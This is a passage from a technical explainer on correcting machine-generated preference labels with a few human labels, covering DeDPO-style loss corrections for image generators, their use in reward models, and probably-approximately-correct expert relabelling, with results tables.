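With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, the multiplier is 4. Suppose the labelling model prefers a painting to a photograph in four similar pairs (label 1), but people would prefer the photograph in all four (label 0), and only one of the pairs has a human label. That pair's target is 1 − 4 = −3, while the other three keep a target of 1. The four targets average 0, the label people would give, so one human label corrects the error across all four pairs, provided that the image generator treats them alike.

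Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, labelled the other 3,750 pairs and agreed with people about 80% of the time. It erred systematically by favouring images in the requested artistic style, while people favoured images that looked like photographs and often overlooked missing details in them. The table gives results on PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human choices between images. Scores for the same image generator typically varied by about 0.01 across random seeds.

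| Image generator and dataset | 1,250 human labels only | With Qwen's labels, uncorrected | With Qwen's labels, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, FiFA | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| SDXL, FiFA | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPDv2 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| SDXL, HPDv2 | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, training with the corrected loss and a quarter of the human labels worked about as well as training on all of them. On HPDv2, even adding 3,750 human labels made almost no difference, so results on that dataset are little evidence for or against the method.

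Another result casts doubt on the first row. The team also tried labels from CLIP, an older model that matches images with text and agreed with people only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA, the corrected loss scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels and 21.91 with Qwen's. CLIP's labels should add almost nothing to the 1,250 human ones, so most of the gain over human labels alone must have another cause, perhaps the stronger training signal from the enlarged targets. The SDXL result is easier to believe, because CLIP's labels gave 22.57, the same as human labels alone, while Qwen's gave 22.83.

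Pham and colleagues argue that their method suits systematic errors better than random ones, and they tested it on both. To create random errors, they reversed 20% of the correct labels, matching Qwen's error rate. The correction improved results by 0.20 points with Qwen's labels and by 0.23 with the random reversals, so this test shows no special advantage for systematic errors. Random errors also did more damage. One possible explanation is that Qwen erred mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label matters less. Another is that PickScore shares some of Qwen's preferences.

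The experiments fit the statistical theory in two other respects. When the team kept about 1,250 human labels and increased the number of Qwen labels from about 4,000 to almost 99,000, the corrected score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 because the human sample had become the limit. When the image generator labelled the pairs itself, the correction added only 0.05 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on FiFA and 0.02 with SDXL. Pham and colleagues had expected self-training to work less well, because once a model has been fitted to the human labels, its own labels hardly differ from them and there is almost nothing to correct.

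### Applying the correction to a reward model

Both teams trained the final system directly, so using the same correction to train a reward model is an inference from their results. The change to the formula is small, because DPO's loss is already a Bradley-Terry loss. The developer replaces DPO's score with the reward model's and leaves out the weights if people labelled a random part of the data:

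$$\mathcal{L}_{RM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{large}\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\hat z_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{small}\big[\mathcal{L}_{BT}(z_i)-\mathcal{L}_{BT}(\hat z_i)\big]$$

The main danger is memorisation. With 4,000 human labels among 100,000, the multiplier in DeDPO's formula rises from 4 to 25, and a pair on which people overrule the labelling model can get a target of −24. The Bradley-Terry loss has no lowest value for a target below 0 or above 1, so a large reward model could memorise these few pairs and push the two scores in each further apart without limit. Its loss would keep falling even if it repeated the labelling model's errors on every other pair. Zrnic and Candès prove their results for a convex loss and a fixed number of parameters, and they leave cases with very many parameters to later work, so their proofs don't cover a neural network with billions of parameters.

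A developer trying this would probably want to give the correction less weight, stop training early and keep some human labels for testing. Prediction-powered inference is better justified for estimating an average, such as the share of pairs on which a finished reward model agrees with people.

### Choosing which items people label

The methods so far use human labels to correct an average and leave the individual errors in the dataset. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, instead have people replace the model's labels where it is least certain, until the whole dataset meets a set standard. The developer chooses an error limit ε, such as 5% of labels, and an acceptable chance α of exceeding it. The procedure has four steps:

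1. A model labels every item and reports its uncertainty U for each.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible threshold u, the developer uses the sample to estimate how many errors would remain if the model's labels stood for all items with uncertainty up to u. To allow for bad luck in the sample, the developer takes an upper confidence limit instead of the estimate itself.
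4. Experts label every item at or above the lowest uncertainty at which this limit exceeds ε.

Suppose the dataset has 10,000 items, and the model mislabels 7% of the 6,000 it is most certain about and 30% of the rest. Keeping its labels for those 6,000 leaves 420 errors, or 4.2% of the whole dataset, so experts have to label roughly the other 4,000.

The guarantee holds even when the uncertainties are inaccurate, but the procedure then sends more items to the experts. Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on datasets with known expert labels, with ε and α both at 5%. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and ResNet-152, an image classifier, labelled the ImageNet pictures.

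| Task | Errors with the model's labels only | Expert labels saved | Errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet pictures | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, and the last column gives the error rate that 95% of the runs stayed below. A simpler rule, in which experts label everything with an uncertainty of at least 10%, left error rates of 10.1% on global warming and 7.1% on misinformation.

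GPT-4o made fewer errors on misinformation than ResNet-152 did on ImageNet, but it saved far fewer expert labels because its stated confidence was a poor indicator of which labels were wrong. With perfect uncertainties, experts would have had to label only about 14% of the misinformation items, rather than the 82% they labelled.

For labelling the political bias of articles, using GPT-4o alone saved 13.8% of the expert labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8.4%. Using both models, with a router trained to choose between them for each article and a new estimate of uncertainty, raised the saving to 41.6%. The router also needs a small set of fully labelled examples to learn from.

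For a reward model, this guarantee is stronger in one way than the agreement filter in Skywork-Reward-V2, because it measures errors against expert labels rather than against other models. But it covers only the total error, and the errors that remain could all favour answers with invented citations. The procedure also assumes the expert's label is correct, which is more reasonable for misinformation than for a choice between two nearly equal answers.

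### What the human sample has to cover

All these methods need some human labels for the target objective. If a model labels 80% of answers as accurate but no person has judged any answers for accuracy, the true share could be any figure.

The human labels also have to come from the same population as the responses whose labels are being corrected. If the 500 responses in the safety example answered ordinary questions and the 10,000 answered attempts to obtain dangerous advice, the 8-point correction could be far off. Density ratios can adjust for a sample with too few of some kinds of answer, but not for one that has none of them.

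A sample that represents the whole dataset well may still contain too few responses on one topic to correct that topic's labels precisely. If 10 of the 500 responses concern medicine, and people disagree with the model on them at the usual rate, the correction for medical answers has a standard error of about 12 points. A developer who suspects a problem with medical answers should have people label more of them.

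An assistant's answers also change as it trains on the reward model, so the correction needs human labels for some of the new answers. At the earlier estimate of $0.67 for comparing two summaries, each round of 500 labels would cost about $335.
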